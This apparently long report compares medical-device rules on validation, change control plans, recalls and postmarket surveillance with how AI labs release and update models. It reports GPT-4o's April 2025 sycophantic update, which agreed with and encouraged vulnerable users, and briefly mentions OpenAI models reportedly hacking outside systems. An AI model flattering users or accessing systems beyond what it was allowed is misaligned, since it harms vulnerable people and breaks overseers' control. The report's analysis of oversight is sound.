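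#### The decision and the reversal

OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from users, despite the testers' unease. It later wrote that this decision "was the wrong call".

Staff watched early use and feedback over the weekend. By Sunday 27 April they could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. The update had been in use for roughly five days.

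OpenAI published its first account on 29 April and attributed the problem to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. The software developer Simon Willison called that post "relatively thin". He was much happier with the longer account of 2 May, which he compared to a good postmortem after a service outage (Willison, 2025). The praise is deserved, since few companies explain in such detail how they came to overrule their own testers.

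In the second account, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates first, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle.

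These promises address the right failures, but blocking launches on qualitative signals requires a rule for who judges those signals. OpenAI didn't say who that would be, or how many uneasy testers would be enough to block a launch.

### Would a device maker have stopped it?

The traceability matrix is the part of design controls most likely to have exposed the missing test for sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec already had an entire section against sycophancy. In a matrix, that section would have been a requirement with no test beside it. A device maker has to verify its design inputs before release, so someone would have had to write a test, and OpenAI employed people who were already studying sycophancy.

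A matrix can show that a test is missing, but it can't show whether the tests it lists are good enough. If someone had filled the empty cell with a test made up of fifty requests for comments on mediocre poems, the update might have passed and still encouraged a person in a mental health crisis.

A design review would have been the next chance to catch the problem. OpenAI describes its choice as whether to hold back an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags" of expert testers. A reviewer with no stake in the update could have suggested investigating the testers' concerns. For example, the team could have written 200 prompts in which a user states a false belief or a reckless plan and counted how often each version agreed, which would probably have taken a few days. If the old version agreed 10% of the time and the new one 20%, a comparison on 200 prompts each would have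 had about an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

A device company's review could also have let the update through. OpenAI weighed its testers' doubts against the other evidence and overruled them, which a review group may also do. OpenAI doesn't say who made the decision or whether they had worked on the update.

Validation might well have missed the fault. The A/B test resembled a good validation study in that real users did their own tasks, but it measured whether people liked the answers. A maker that had defined the user's need as an assistant people enjoy would have missed the fault too, and would have signed a report confirming that the product met that need.

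Harm to a few people also barely changes an average. Suppose 10,000 people try a new version, and approval rises from 70% to 73%. If the model gives ten of them dangerous encouragement and all ten give it a thumbs-down, approval falls by only 0.1 percentage points. In practice, some of the ten would probably give it a thumbs-up. Among 500 million users, the same rate of dangerous encouragement would affect 500,000 people.

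A risk file could have helped here by listing "agrees with a user who is deluded or suicidal" as a hazardous situation with its own test, whatever the average user thought. The hazard was foreseeable, since OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy. But OpenAI admits that it hadn't paid much attention to how many people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A file written a year earlier, for the uses the company then had in mind, could have left out the people most at risk.

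The usual paperwork under either regime would not have been a substitute for a slower rollout. OpenAI expanded the update from a small test group to all users in about two days. A week at 1% of users would still have reached about 5 million people, probably enough for the same complaints to appear. But someone would have had to read those complaints, because the A/B test had also used a small group and OpenAI looked mainly at aggregate measures.

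### What a 510(k) clearance proves

The regulator's review on the most common route to the US market is often fairly undemanding. The comparison so far has assumed a demanding review and a device maker that follows its procedures well.

Under US law, a new device is substantially equivalent to its predicate if it has the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. A device with the same intended use but different technological characteristics also qualifies if the differences don't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness and the data show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker usually doesn't have to show that patients do better with the device than without it.

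The predicate may have come to market by comparison with an earlier device. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that gaps in evidence can pass down a chain of these comparisons, because many of the earlier devices lack rigorous clinical validation too. Small losses can also add up. Suppose the first program in a chain detects 90% of tumours, and each successor is allowed to score two percentage points lower than its predicate. The fifth successor could then detect only 80%, even though every program in the chain passed its comparison.

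The figure of three devices in that title counts only those tested on patient outcomes, meaning whether patients live longer or stay healthier when doctors use the device. This is a higher standard than validation. The IDx-DR trial was a careful study in real clinics, but it measured whether the program found retinopathy, not whether fewer people went blind.

In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a less demanding standard, looking for any clinical performance study in the public records of 903 devices that the FDA had authorized by August 2024. They found one for only 505 devices (56%). There was none for 218, and the records didn't settle the question for the other 180.

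Light evidence can be reasonable for some of these products. Radiology accounts for 78% of the cleared devices. If a program only measures an organ on a scan and a radiologist checks the measurement, a reviewer may learn most of what matters from a test on stored images. The case for light evidence is much weaker when the doctor can't easily see the software's mistakes.

Comparison with a predecessor also misled OpenAI. A regulator that compared the April update with the previous GPT-4o on the measures OpenAI had chosen would have seen an improvement.

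### Do devices with less evidence fail more often?

Recalls offer one way to check whether thin evidence matters. In a recall, a company corrects or removes a product that breaks the law or could harm people. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, JAMA Health Forum, 2025) matched 950 AI-enabled devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. The study sorted the devices by whether the FDA's summaries reported a prospective trial, a test on existing data, or no validation.

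Sixty of the devices (6.3%) had been recalled. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, which gave 182 events. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 involved delayed or lost functions. Seventy-nine events (43.4%) occurred within twelve months of clearance, roughly double the share for all 510(k) devices. The researchers suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

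Lee and colleagues estimated which devices were more likely to be recalled, adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty. Devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds (2.4 to 14.6). Those companies made 53.2% of the devices but accounted for 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues think pressure from investors to launch quickly may be a reason, but they call for further study.

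There are other explanations. A large company may sell more units, hear about more faults and have more staff to handle recalls, so a recall can be a sign that the company was watching for faults. Some of the recalls also had little to do with AI. Fourteen involved physical hazards and thirteen biochemical ones, and testing the algorithm would not have prevented most of those. The study relied on public reports of validation, so it would count a company that tested its device but didn't report it as having done no validation.

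A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. This objection is weak because the researchers took their recall data from the FDA's own public database.

The 2026 study by Ren and colleagues is a more serious challenge. It covered a similar set of devices but looked at the time from authorization to recall, and it included other features of each device and reports of problems from the US and Europe. In the raw figures, recalls were again less common among devices with a clinical performance study (2.6%) than among those without one (7.8%).

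The gap was smaller in the full analysis. For a typical device with no reported problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year was 3.7% with a clinical study (range 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (range 1.6% to 16.8%). The ranges largely overlap, so the data are compatible with no difference.

Recall rates differed much more clearly between products with and without hardware. Of the devices that combined software with hardware, 12.1% were recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone programs. Lee and colleagues didn't adjust for this difference, which may explain part of their result. Thin evidence before release probably raises the risk of a recall, but neither study shows by how much, and 43 recalled devices are too few to settle the question.

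Ren and colleagues also found that problems with how people used a device were among those most strongly linked to recall, though this estimate was again very uncertain. Validation with real users is the step most likely to find such problems, which a comparison on stored images can't detect.

Lee and colleagues suggest either requiring prospective testing or issuing clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. Expiring clearances would add something like staged release to device law, with a regulator deciding whether the product may move to the next stage.

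### Outsiders with the power to refuse

Despite these weaknesses, the FDA can refuse a release and enforce its refusal. In *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Rost (2026) rates six ways of governing AI on several criteria, including accountability, which Rost takes to mean that an outside body can see what a company does, demand reasons for it and impose consequences. The FDA gets the top rating, partly because it can withdraw an authorization. Rost describes the labs' voluntary commitments as the weakest institutional design of the six. Rost acknowledges that these are one person's judgments, but these three conditions for accountability are useful for examining the newest arrangement for the labs.

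On 29 September 2026, the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US administration's name for AI). According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the one-page document calls for four layers of checks, with roles for outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

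The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to do.

| What each company promised | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | December 2026 |
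| Engage an auditor from outside | December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for these controls | January 2027 |
| Try to have an independent committee of its board meet and check compliance | January 2027 |

The controls should, among other things, make sure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This aim is more specific than general safety, and an auditor could test it. But the auditors arrive a month before the minimum standards, and each company sets its own. An auditor that starts in early January may have to wait for the standard or help write it. If it helps write the standard, it would later be checking its own work. Stan also points out that the auditors have no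 deadline for finishing.

The accord may meet the first of Rost's three conditions, because an auditor inside the company could see a good deal. The board committee could demand reasons. But none of the five commitments gives anyone outside the company the power to delay a release, and the US has no licensing system for frontier models, though some people have proposed one.

| Outside body | Who chooses it | Can it stop a release? |
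|---|---|---|
| FDA | The law | Yes, for devices that need authorization |
| EU notified body | The maker, from a list of bodies that governments have designated | Yes, by refusing a certificate |
| UK AI Security Institute | The lab decides whether to submit a model | No |
| METR | The lab, by agreement | No |
| Auditor under the accord | The lab | The published commitments give it no such power |

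An audit can still have value when the lab pays for it, and device makers also pay their notified bodies. But a government can remove a careless notified body from the official list, and a maker can't sell its device over a notified body's refusal. A lab could dismiss a critical auditor and release its model the same day, though it would get some bad publicity.

Executives can also ignore internal warnings. Basu describes a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI executives had dismissed staff warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A device maker's executives can do the same, but inspectors can later ask for the review records.

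Outside auditors depend on employees who will talk to them, so a lab that hires auditors should agree with them in writing, before the work begins, on which employees may speak to them, what those employees may share, and who settles disagreements.

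## Changing a system after release

A decision to release a system applies to one version of it. Device makers and AI labs both change their systems after release, and any change can invalidate earlier test results. Device law therefore requires change control, which means the maker must review, test, approve and record each change before the new version reaches patients.

The FDA's *General Principles of Software Validation* (2002) reports on 3,140 device recalls from 1992 to 1998. The FDA attributed 242 of them (7.7%) to software failures. In 192 of those (79%), the maker had introduced the defect while changing the software after its first production and distribution.

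These figures leave out the changes that went well, so they don't show that a typical change is dangerous. Each revision also gives the maker another chance to introduce a defect. But thorough testing of the first version alone could not have caught most of the software defects that led to recalls in those years.

### Why a small change needs a wide test

The FDA argues that software needs more control than hardware, although the speed and ease of changing it can lead managers to think it needs less. A small change in one place can cause a serious problem in another, and the people who make the change may not have written the original program. The maker therefore has to work out how a change could affect the whole system, then run regression tests to check that it hasn't harmed parts of the program it wasn't meant to touch.

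Suppose faulty thermometers keep setting off the imaginary sepsis program, so a programmer makes it ignore any temperature above 41°C. This stops the false alerts, but a few patients with sepsis have fevers that high, and the program now treats them as if nobody had taken their temperature. A test of the thermometer fix alone would pass, but a regression test could reveal the missed patients if the test set included some.

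Regression testing is harder after retraining a neural network than after changing ordinary code. In ordinary code, a programmer can trace which functions use a variable such as temperature. Retraining can adjust all of a network's parameters together, so any output may change, and the regression test has to cover everything the device does.

An update can also change results for individual patients without changing average performance. Two versions of the sepsis program might each catch 340 of 400 cases, even though the new one misses 20 that the old one caught and catches 20 others. Nurses who had learned which patients the old version tended to miss would have to learn this again for the new one.

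### When a US change needs a new submission

The maker of a device cleared through a 510(k) needs a new clearance for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and for any major change to the intended use. The rule is broader for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness needs a supplement to the approval, with some exceptions. The maker tests and documents changes below these thresholds under its own quality system.

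*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues, 2025) counts 53,315 supplements for 1,678 approved devices up to the end of 2024, or about 32 per device. It also reports that approval of some AI devices has taken more than a year.

Such waits encourage the maker to leave a model as it is, even when it could improve with each new batch of data. Leaving it unchanged also has risks, because the model can slowly become less accurate as hospitals buy new scanners and their patients change.

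### The three parts of a change plan

In December 2022, Congress gave predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) a basis in law. The manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and the FDA reviews them together. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it lists without another submission.

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains how to write such a plan for an AI-enabled device. The current edition, reissued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts. The table applies them to the sepsis program, using invented details.

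| Part | What it contains | Entry for the sepsis program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A short list of specific changes, how often they will happen, whether software or people will make them, and whether every site gets the same version | Retrain the model on newer records from adult general wards to reduce false alerts, at most twice a year. Staff install the same version in every hospital. |
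| Modification protocol | Rules for handling data, retraining, testing and updating, with pass marks | Test on records from hospitals that supplied no training data. False alerts must fall by at least a fifth, and sensitivity may be at most 3 points lower than before. Install in two hospitals first, and roll back if nurses there report more than a set number of missed cases. |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others, and how the tests address them | A model that raises fewer alerts may miss older patients, who can have sepsis without a fever. The protocol therefore tests patients over 75 separately. |

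The impact assessment has to cover combinations of changes because changes can interact, as they did in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The protocol should also include a table that links each planned change to its methods, like a traceability matrix.

A plan can cover better performance, new sources of the same kind of data, and a few new inputs. The device must keep its intended use. The FDA gives hypothetical examples of where the limit lies:

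- A maker validates a program for skin lesions with one camera. Its plan lets it add smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. It can't add a heat-sensing camera or offer the program directly to patients under the same plan.
- A maker retrains a hospital monitoring program to reduce false alarms, as planned. It then notices that the new model can also predict that a patient will become unstable before this happens. To advertise that ability, it needs a new submission.
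- A maker retrains a program that recommends ventilator settings. The change is in the plan, but the maker has to judge the results against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission.

The monitoring example resembles what often happens at AI labs, where new general-purpose models turn out to have abilities that nobody planned. A device maker may find such an ability by accident, but it can't sell the device for that purpose until the FDA has reviewed the evidence.

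If a new version fails its pass marks, the maker must record the failure and leave the change out. But only an "unresolvable" failure blocks a change, as Baumhardt (2025) points out in *Small Change*, a post about the December 2024 edition. The maker may test again if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a corrupted data file. This is sensible, but the maker itself decides what caused the failure, so an inspector should ask how many times the maker tested a version before it passed.

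The guidance isn't binding, but a maker must follow its plan once it is authorized. Departing from the plan generally makes the device adulterated and misbranded under the law, and most changes to the plan need a new submission. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) says users should learn from the labelling that the device has a plan and, after each update, what changed and what evidence supports the change.

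Under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the FDA reviews the method for making a change instead of the finished change. It normally doesn't see the results before the change reaches patients, and it doesn't intend to review the change again when the maker next submits the device. This works well if the plan's acceptance criteria are good, but a weak criterion can let through several poor versions before anyone outside the company looks at the data.

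Carvalho and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, the FDA had authorized 1,016 AI-enabled devices, only 15 of which had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

### Fibresolve, a device that changed under its plan

Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF) is scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors have to tell it apart from more than 200 other lung diseases, and sometimes need a surgical biopsy to do so. Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses a chest CT scan and reports whether the patient probably has IPF. The FDA authorized it in 2024 through the De Novo route, as an aid for doctors to use before invasive tests.

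*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the first update under the device's predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second neural network, which analyzes the scan together with the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath). The program then combines the two networks' results. If any of the three patient details is missing, it uses version 1.

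The plan required version 2 to pass the same tests as version 1: a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Version 2 also had to be "non-inferior" to version 1, with a margin of 10 percentage points. IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had IPF.

| Measure | Floor | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 30% | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
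| Specificity | 80% | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed every test but missed 46 of the 83 people with IPF, and 26 of the 63 patients it flagged did not have the disease. Among patients whose lung capacity was close to normal, both versions detected only 11.8% of IPF cases. A missed case does less harm here than in a screening program, because the patient can still have the tests that doctors would have ordered anyway. A false alarm may matter more if it leads a doctor to skip a biopsy.

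#### What non-inferiority means

A non-inferiority test checks whether the data can rule out that the new version is worse than the old one by more than a stated margin. An ordinary comparison can't do this, because a test on ten patients may find no significant difference between two versions only because ten patients are too few to show one.

In a non-inferiority test, the maker assumes that the new version is worse by at least the margin and has to collect enough evidence to reject that assumption. The maker succeeds if the confidence interval for the difference (new minus old) lies entirely above the negative of the margin. The table shows four possible results with a margin of 10 points.

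| Interval for new minus old, in points | Non-inferior? | What the data show |
|---|---|---|
| +1 to +8 | Yes | The new version is better |
| −1.2 to +9.1 (Fibresolve's sensitivity) | Yes | The new version may be slightly worse or clearly better |
| −7 to −2 | Yes | The new version is worse, but by less than the margin |
| −14 to +12 | No | The test was too small to tell |

A version can therefore pass even when the data show it is worse. Regulators accept this partly because a change may bring other benefits, such as fewer false alarms. A margin of zero would also be impractical, because a new version exactly as good as the old one would almost always fail.

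#### Ten patients

The two versions of Fibresolve gave different results for only 10 of the 300 patients. The published rates and intervals imply that version 2 detected IPF in four patients whom version 1 had missed and corrected four of version 1's false alarms. They also imply that version 2 missed one patient with IPF whom version 1 had detected and raised one new false alarm.

Version 2 was right about eight of these patients and version 1 about two. If the versions were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would happen about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues accept that the improvement was modest and not statistically significant.

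The paper also reports a *p*-value of 1.00 from a test that compares the two versions' answers. That value fits a comparison of how many patients each version flagged, which was 63 for both. Equal counts would not prove that the versions are equally accurate.

Fibresolve is meant for thin-slice scans of diagnostic quality, which 137 of the patients had. In this group, version 2 detected IPF in 23 of the 40 people who had it, and version 1 detected it in 22.

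### How strong is the Fibresolve evidence?

IMVARIA tested version 2 on the same patients it had used for version 1, which made the comparison more precise because differences between patients largely cancel out. With two separate groups of this size, the interval for the difference in sensitivity would have extended about 15 points either way instead of about 5, and version 2 would have passed narrowly at best.

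The drawback of reusing the test data is that IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had done on these 300 patients. In its guidance, the FDA asks makers who reuse test data how they will avoid tuning a model to it, even unintentionally. IMVARIA didn't train either version on these patients, but a maker can also tune a model to a test set by testing several candidates on it.

If a maker built 20 candidates that were exactly as good as version 1 and tested each on these patients, the best would probably appear about 5 points more sensitive by luck alone. Nothing suggests that IMVARIA did this, and the paper describes a single change that the plan had specified in advance. But a maker that reuses its test set should record how many candidates it tried.

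The patient records in the study by Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues date from 2005 to 2018 and come from two US centres, and 86% of the patients were White. The researchers acknowledge that their study is not an independent validation on new patients. The FDA recommends that plans explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data, so that the results still apply to current patients and care.

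#### A margin that grows with uncertainty

A margin of 10 points is wide for a program that catches 41% of cases, because a version that caught only 31% would miss about a quarter of the people version 1 had caught.

The reason for choosing 10 points is also weak. IMVARIA set the margin as the distance between the estimate of version 1's performance, 41%, and the lower end of its confidence interval, 31%. If the first study had been a quarter of the size, the interval would have been about twice as wide, and the same reasoning would have allowed a loss of about 20 points. A maker that knew less about its first version could therefore release a worse second one. A better margin would depend on how many more missed cases doctors and patients would accept in return for the benefits of the change.

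In this study, however, the floor was stricter than the margin. To show at the usual 5% significance level that its sensitivity was above 30%, version 2 had to detect IPF in at least 33 of the 83 people who had it. Version 1 had detected it in 34, so version 2 could miss only one more case than version 1.

The floor was this strict only because the study was small. With thousands of patients, a version that caught 32% would pass both tests despite being 9 percentage points worse than version 1. Reviewers of a PCCP should therefore work out the worst version that could pass with the planned number of patients.

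#### Who did the test

The Fibresolve paper lists three author affiliations: IMVARIA, Ahfad University for Women in Sudan, and the University of California, Los Angeles. In the IDx-DR trial, an outside firm kept the results from the maker until the data were final. The Fibresolve paper describes no such arrangement for version 2. The full design and training procedure are confidential.

This doesn't make the numbers wrong. The plan set the margin in advance, and the published counts let outsiders check much of the arithmetic. The study is reasonable evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1 on patients like these, but it is too small to show that version 2 is better.

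### How small losses add up

Small losses can build up over a series of updates, as they can along a chain of 510(k) predicates. Suppose a maker allows each new version of a program to be up to 5 points less sensitive than the one before, and each version loses 4. The table shows this case, with tests large enough to measure sensitivity exactly.

| Version | Sensitivity | Compared with the previous version | Compared with version 1 |
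|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | | |
| 2 | 86% | 4 points lower: pass | 4 points lower: pass |
| 3 | 82% | 4 points lower: pass | 8 points lower: fail |
| 4 | 78% | 4 points lower: pass | 12 points lower: fail |

Statisticians call this gradual decline "bio-creep". In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng and colleagues (2019) simulated series of updates under different approval rules. Bio-creep occurred regularly under simple rules that didn't limit the overall rate of wrong approvals. Two rules that limited that rate controlled bio-creep and still approved most of the useful changes.

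A fixed reference version prevents the decline shown in the table. If every new version has to stay within 5 points of version 1, losses across successive releases can't add up to more than 5 points.

But comparing only with version 1 would let a maker undo later improvements. If version 1 catches 80% of cases, version 2 catches 90% and version 3 catches 81%, version 3 passes the comparison with version 1 even though it misses nearly twice as many cases as version 2. The FDA therefore recommends testing each new version against both the original and the latest one.

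With either comparison, a version that is too weak can pass by luck. If each such version has a 5% chance of passing and a maker tests 20 of them over the years, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. One simple remedy is to divide the 5% across all 20 tests, which allows each a 0.25% chance of a wrong pass but requires more patients per test.

According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), earlier statistical rules of this kind control errors only if the data keep coming from an unchanging source. Patients and equipment change, so a maker needs to keep the original version working and run both versions on data from recent patients. The original's score on scans from ten years ago is a much poorer basis for comparison.

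Under US law, a company that compares its new device with a predicate that has a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) must use the version of the predicate that existed before any changes under the plan. An updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA has reviewed and cleared it in a later submission.

### How AI labs change their models

Labs sell access to many of their models through an API, and the version names often include a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06. A developer who chooses a dated version gets the same model until the lab retires it, while a name without a date may refer to whichever version is newest. The lab may still change the safety filters and other software around a dated version.

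People who use a chat product usually have less control, because the lab decides when to replace the model or rewrite its system prompt. Users may learn of a change only afterwards or not at all. For example, OpenAI did not announce the faulty GPT-4o update of April 2025 in advance.

Labs also retire old versions, partly because running them costs money. In 2025 Anthropic's policy was to give customers at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, which is little time for a developer to validate a replacement. Chat users may get no notice. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5. Many users complained, and within days OpenAI restored it for those who paid.

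Once a lab retires a model and makes it unavailable, outsiders can't run it on new questions to find out whether its successor is worse. Anthropic promised in November 2025 to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This makes later comparisons possible, but only if Anthropic runs them or lets others do so.

| Question | Device updated under a PCCP | Dated model on an API | Model in a chat product |
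|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides when a user gets a new version? | The maker, within the plan | The developer, until the lab retires the old version | The lab |
| What must the new version pass? | Pass marks that the FDA has reviewed | The lab's release criteria at the time | The lab's release criteria at the time, which may be lighter for small updates |
| What do users receive? | Updated labelling, with a version history or release notes | A new version name and, for major models, a system card | Sometimes a release note |
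| Who can still compare it with the old version? | The maker, which should test against the original | Anyone with access, until retirement | Usually only the lab |

#### A comparison that can't fail

A new system card often includes a useful comparison between the model and earlier ones. But the lab rarely states in advance how much worse a score may get before it holds the model back, so there is usually no result that would count as a failure.

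In OpenAI's tests of compliance with the Model Spec, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 2 percentage points lower than GPT-5 Thinking. The tests used 596 prompts, and the confidence interval for the change runs from about −6 to +2 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. OpenAI published no margin for a non-inferiority test, and the choice of margin would decide the result. GPT-5.4 Thinking would fail with a margin of 5 points and pass with a margin of 10.

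Both models answered the same prompts, so OpenAI could get a narrower interval by comparing their answers prompt by prompt, as IMVARIA did with its patients. This would take almost no extra work.

The labs have good reasons not to copy medical device practice in full. A model that gains many new abilities can't stay within a short list of changes written a year earlier. Labs also need to correct dangerous behaviour quickly. If OpenAI had waited for a regulator before correcting GPT-4o's sycophancy, the sycophantic version would have stayed in use longer.

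These reasons apply much less to a routine update of an existing model. A lab knows in advance that it will adjust a chat model's tone or retrain it on fresh data. It could write down beforehand which scores it will check, how far each may fall, and which earlier version it will use for comparison.

### Planned changes in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a product meets the law, when a company substantially modifies a high-risk AI system. Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn after release doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and described it in the documents for the first assessment. This works much like a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), but the article doesn't set out the detailed contents that the FDA recommends.

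The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the first assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. Carvalho and colleagues complain that the Act gives no clear definition, which is slightly too harsh, but a maker must still work out when retraining "affects" compliance. The Act calls on the European Commission to publish guidelines on this.

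The exception will matter little in practice for some time, because in July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk medical devices to August 2028. It also allowed the Commission to limit the Act's requirements where device law already gives equivalent protection.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation does not yet provide for predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). An update can count as a significant change and lead to a new assessment, and many makers therefore sell a model that never changes. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding PCCPs to the regulation. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026), the proposal was still in the legislative process in late August 2026.

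Freyer and colleagues welcome the plans but consider them only a partial solution, because a maker can list only the changes it can foresee. They add that US experience shows a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. Some of them, including one who works for the device maker Philips, have an interest in easier updates, but their recommendation is fairly cautious. They want EU guidance to specify what evidence and monitoring a maker needs for changes outside its plan, and when such a change should lead to a new assessment.

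Some systems fit poorly into any list of planned changes. An AI agent might answer a doctor's question by searching PubMed, a database of medical research that grows every day. Even if the maker leaves the model unchanged for a year, the agent could answer the same question differently in December than in January. The maker could restrict the agent to a fixed copy of the database, but the agent would then miss new findings, including drug warnings. Alternatively, the maker could let the agent search the growing database and test it at regular intervals, using a fixed set of questions and pass marks set in advance.

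A medical product built on a general-purpose model can also change when the model does. Khan and Saeed (2026) warn in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the developer may retrain the model, which can alter the product's clinical behaviour without any action by the hospital using the product.

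## Learning from failures after release

A program can pass every test and still fail on a hospital ward, even if nobody has changed it since release. Device law requires makers to collect and analyse safety information after a device is on sale, which is called postmarket surveillance. It also specifies whom they must tell about a failure and how they must deal with the cause. AI labs decide most of this for themselves, although some laws now require them to report the most serious incidents.

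### From a complaint to a recall

Suppose a nurse phones the maker of the imaginary sepsis program to say that it gave no alert for a patient who then went into septic shock. Under ISO 13485, this call is a complaint, as is any other written, electronic or spoken claim that a released device fell short in safety, performance or ease of use. The maker has to record the complaint and either investigate it or write down why it won't.

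The maker must also decide whether to report the event to the FDA. It has to report deaths and serious injuries linked to the device, as well as malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again, so a near miss can be reportable. The maker has 30 calendar days from learning of the event, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Hospitals have ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the maker, or a serious injury to the maker.

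Investigators find that the hospital's laboratory had started sending one blood result in a different unit, which made very ill patients look healthy. Converting that hospital's results is a correction, because it repairs the fault in one place. Corrective action removes the cause, for example by making the program reject any result without a recognised unit and warn the staff. Preventive action deals with similar weaknesses that haven't yet caused a failure, such as temperatures that arrive without a unit.

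Corrective and preventive action (CAPA) also requires the maker to check that the fix worked and did no new harm. Here the maker could test the program with results in the wrong unit from every laboratory system it supports, then review missed cases at all sites for three months. A maker that closes the file once programmers have installed the fix has not gathered evidence that it is safe and effective.

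If the maker sends the new version to every hospital to reduce a risk to health, this counts as a recall under US law, even though no hospital returns anything. The maker must report it to the FDA within ten working days of starting. The FDA numbers its recall classes in the opposite order to its device classes, so a class I recall is the most serious kind. Makers begin most recalls themselves, but the FDA can order one if a device would probably cause serious harm or death.

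An FDA inspector can trace one complaint through the investigation, the decision on whether to report it to the FDA, and the corrective and preventive action (CAPA) record. The inspector can also compare complaints. Forty similar complaints, each closed as "user error", suggest a design problem that the maker never looked for.

Learning from a failure starts with someone noticing it. Suppose 50 hospitals each have four sepsis cases a month, and the sensitivity of the program they use to detect sepsis falls from 85% to 75%. The program now misses 20 more cases a month in total, but each hospital sees an average of one extra missed case every two and a half months, so quite possibly none of them will report a problem.

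### What the FDA's database contains

The FDA keeps the reports it receives in a public database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examines MAUDE reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023. Its data cover 823 devices and 943 reports.

Two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux system that identifies microbes has 319, mostly for naming the wrong organism, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor has 275, mostly for wrong readings. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but that doesn't fit their own breakdown, in which the four largest product types make up only 82%. Most AI devices have no reports. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, which covers devices cleared up to July 2023, found reported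 adverse events for only 5.2% of them.

A device without reports may be safe, or its users may not report problems. Readers can't tell which from the database, because it doesn't record how often people use each device. Babic and colleagues add that the two products with the most reports may simply have the makers that report most diligently.

The reports are also less complete for AI devices than for devices in general.

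| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations matter most here, because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another. Makers sometimes can't get the missing information themselves. In one case, DarioHealth wrote that the user had refused to help its staff find the fault.

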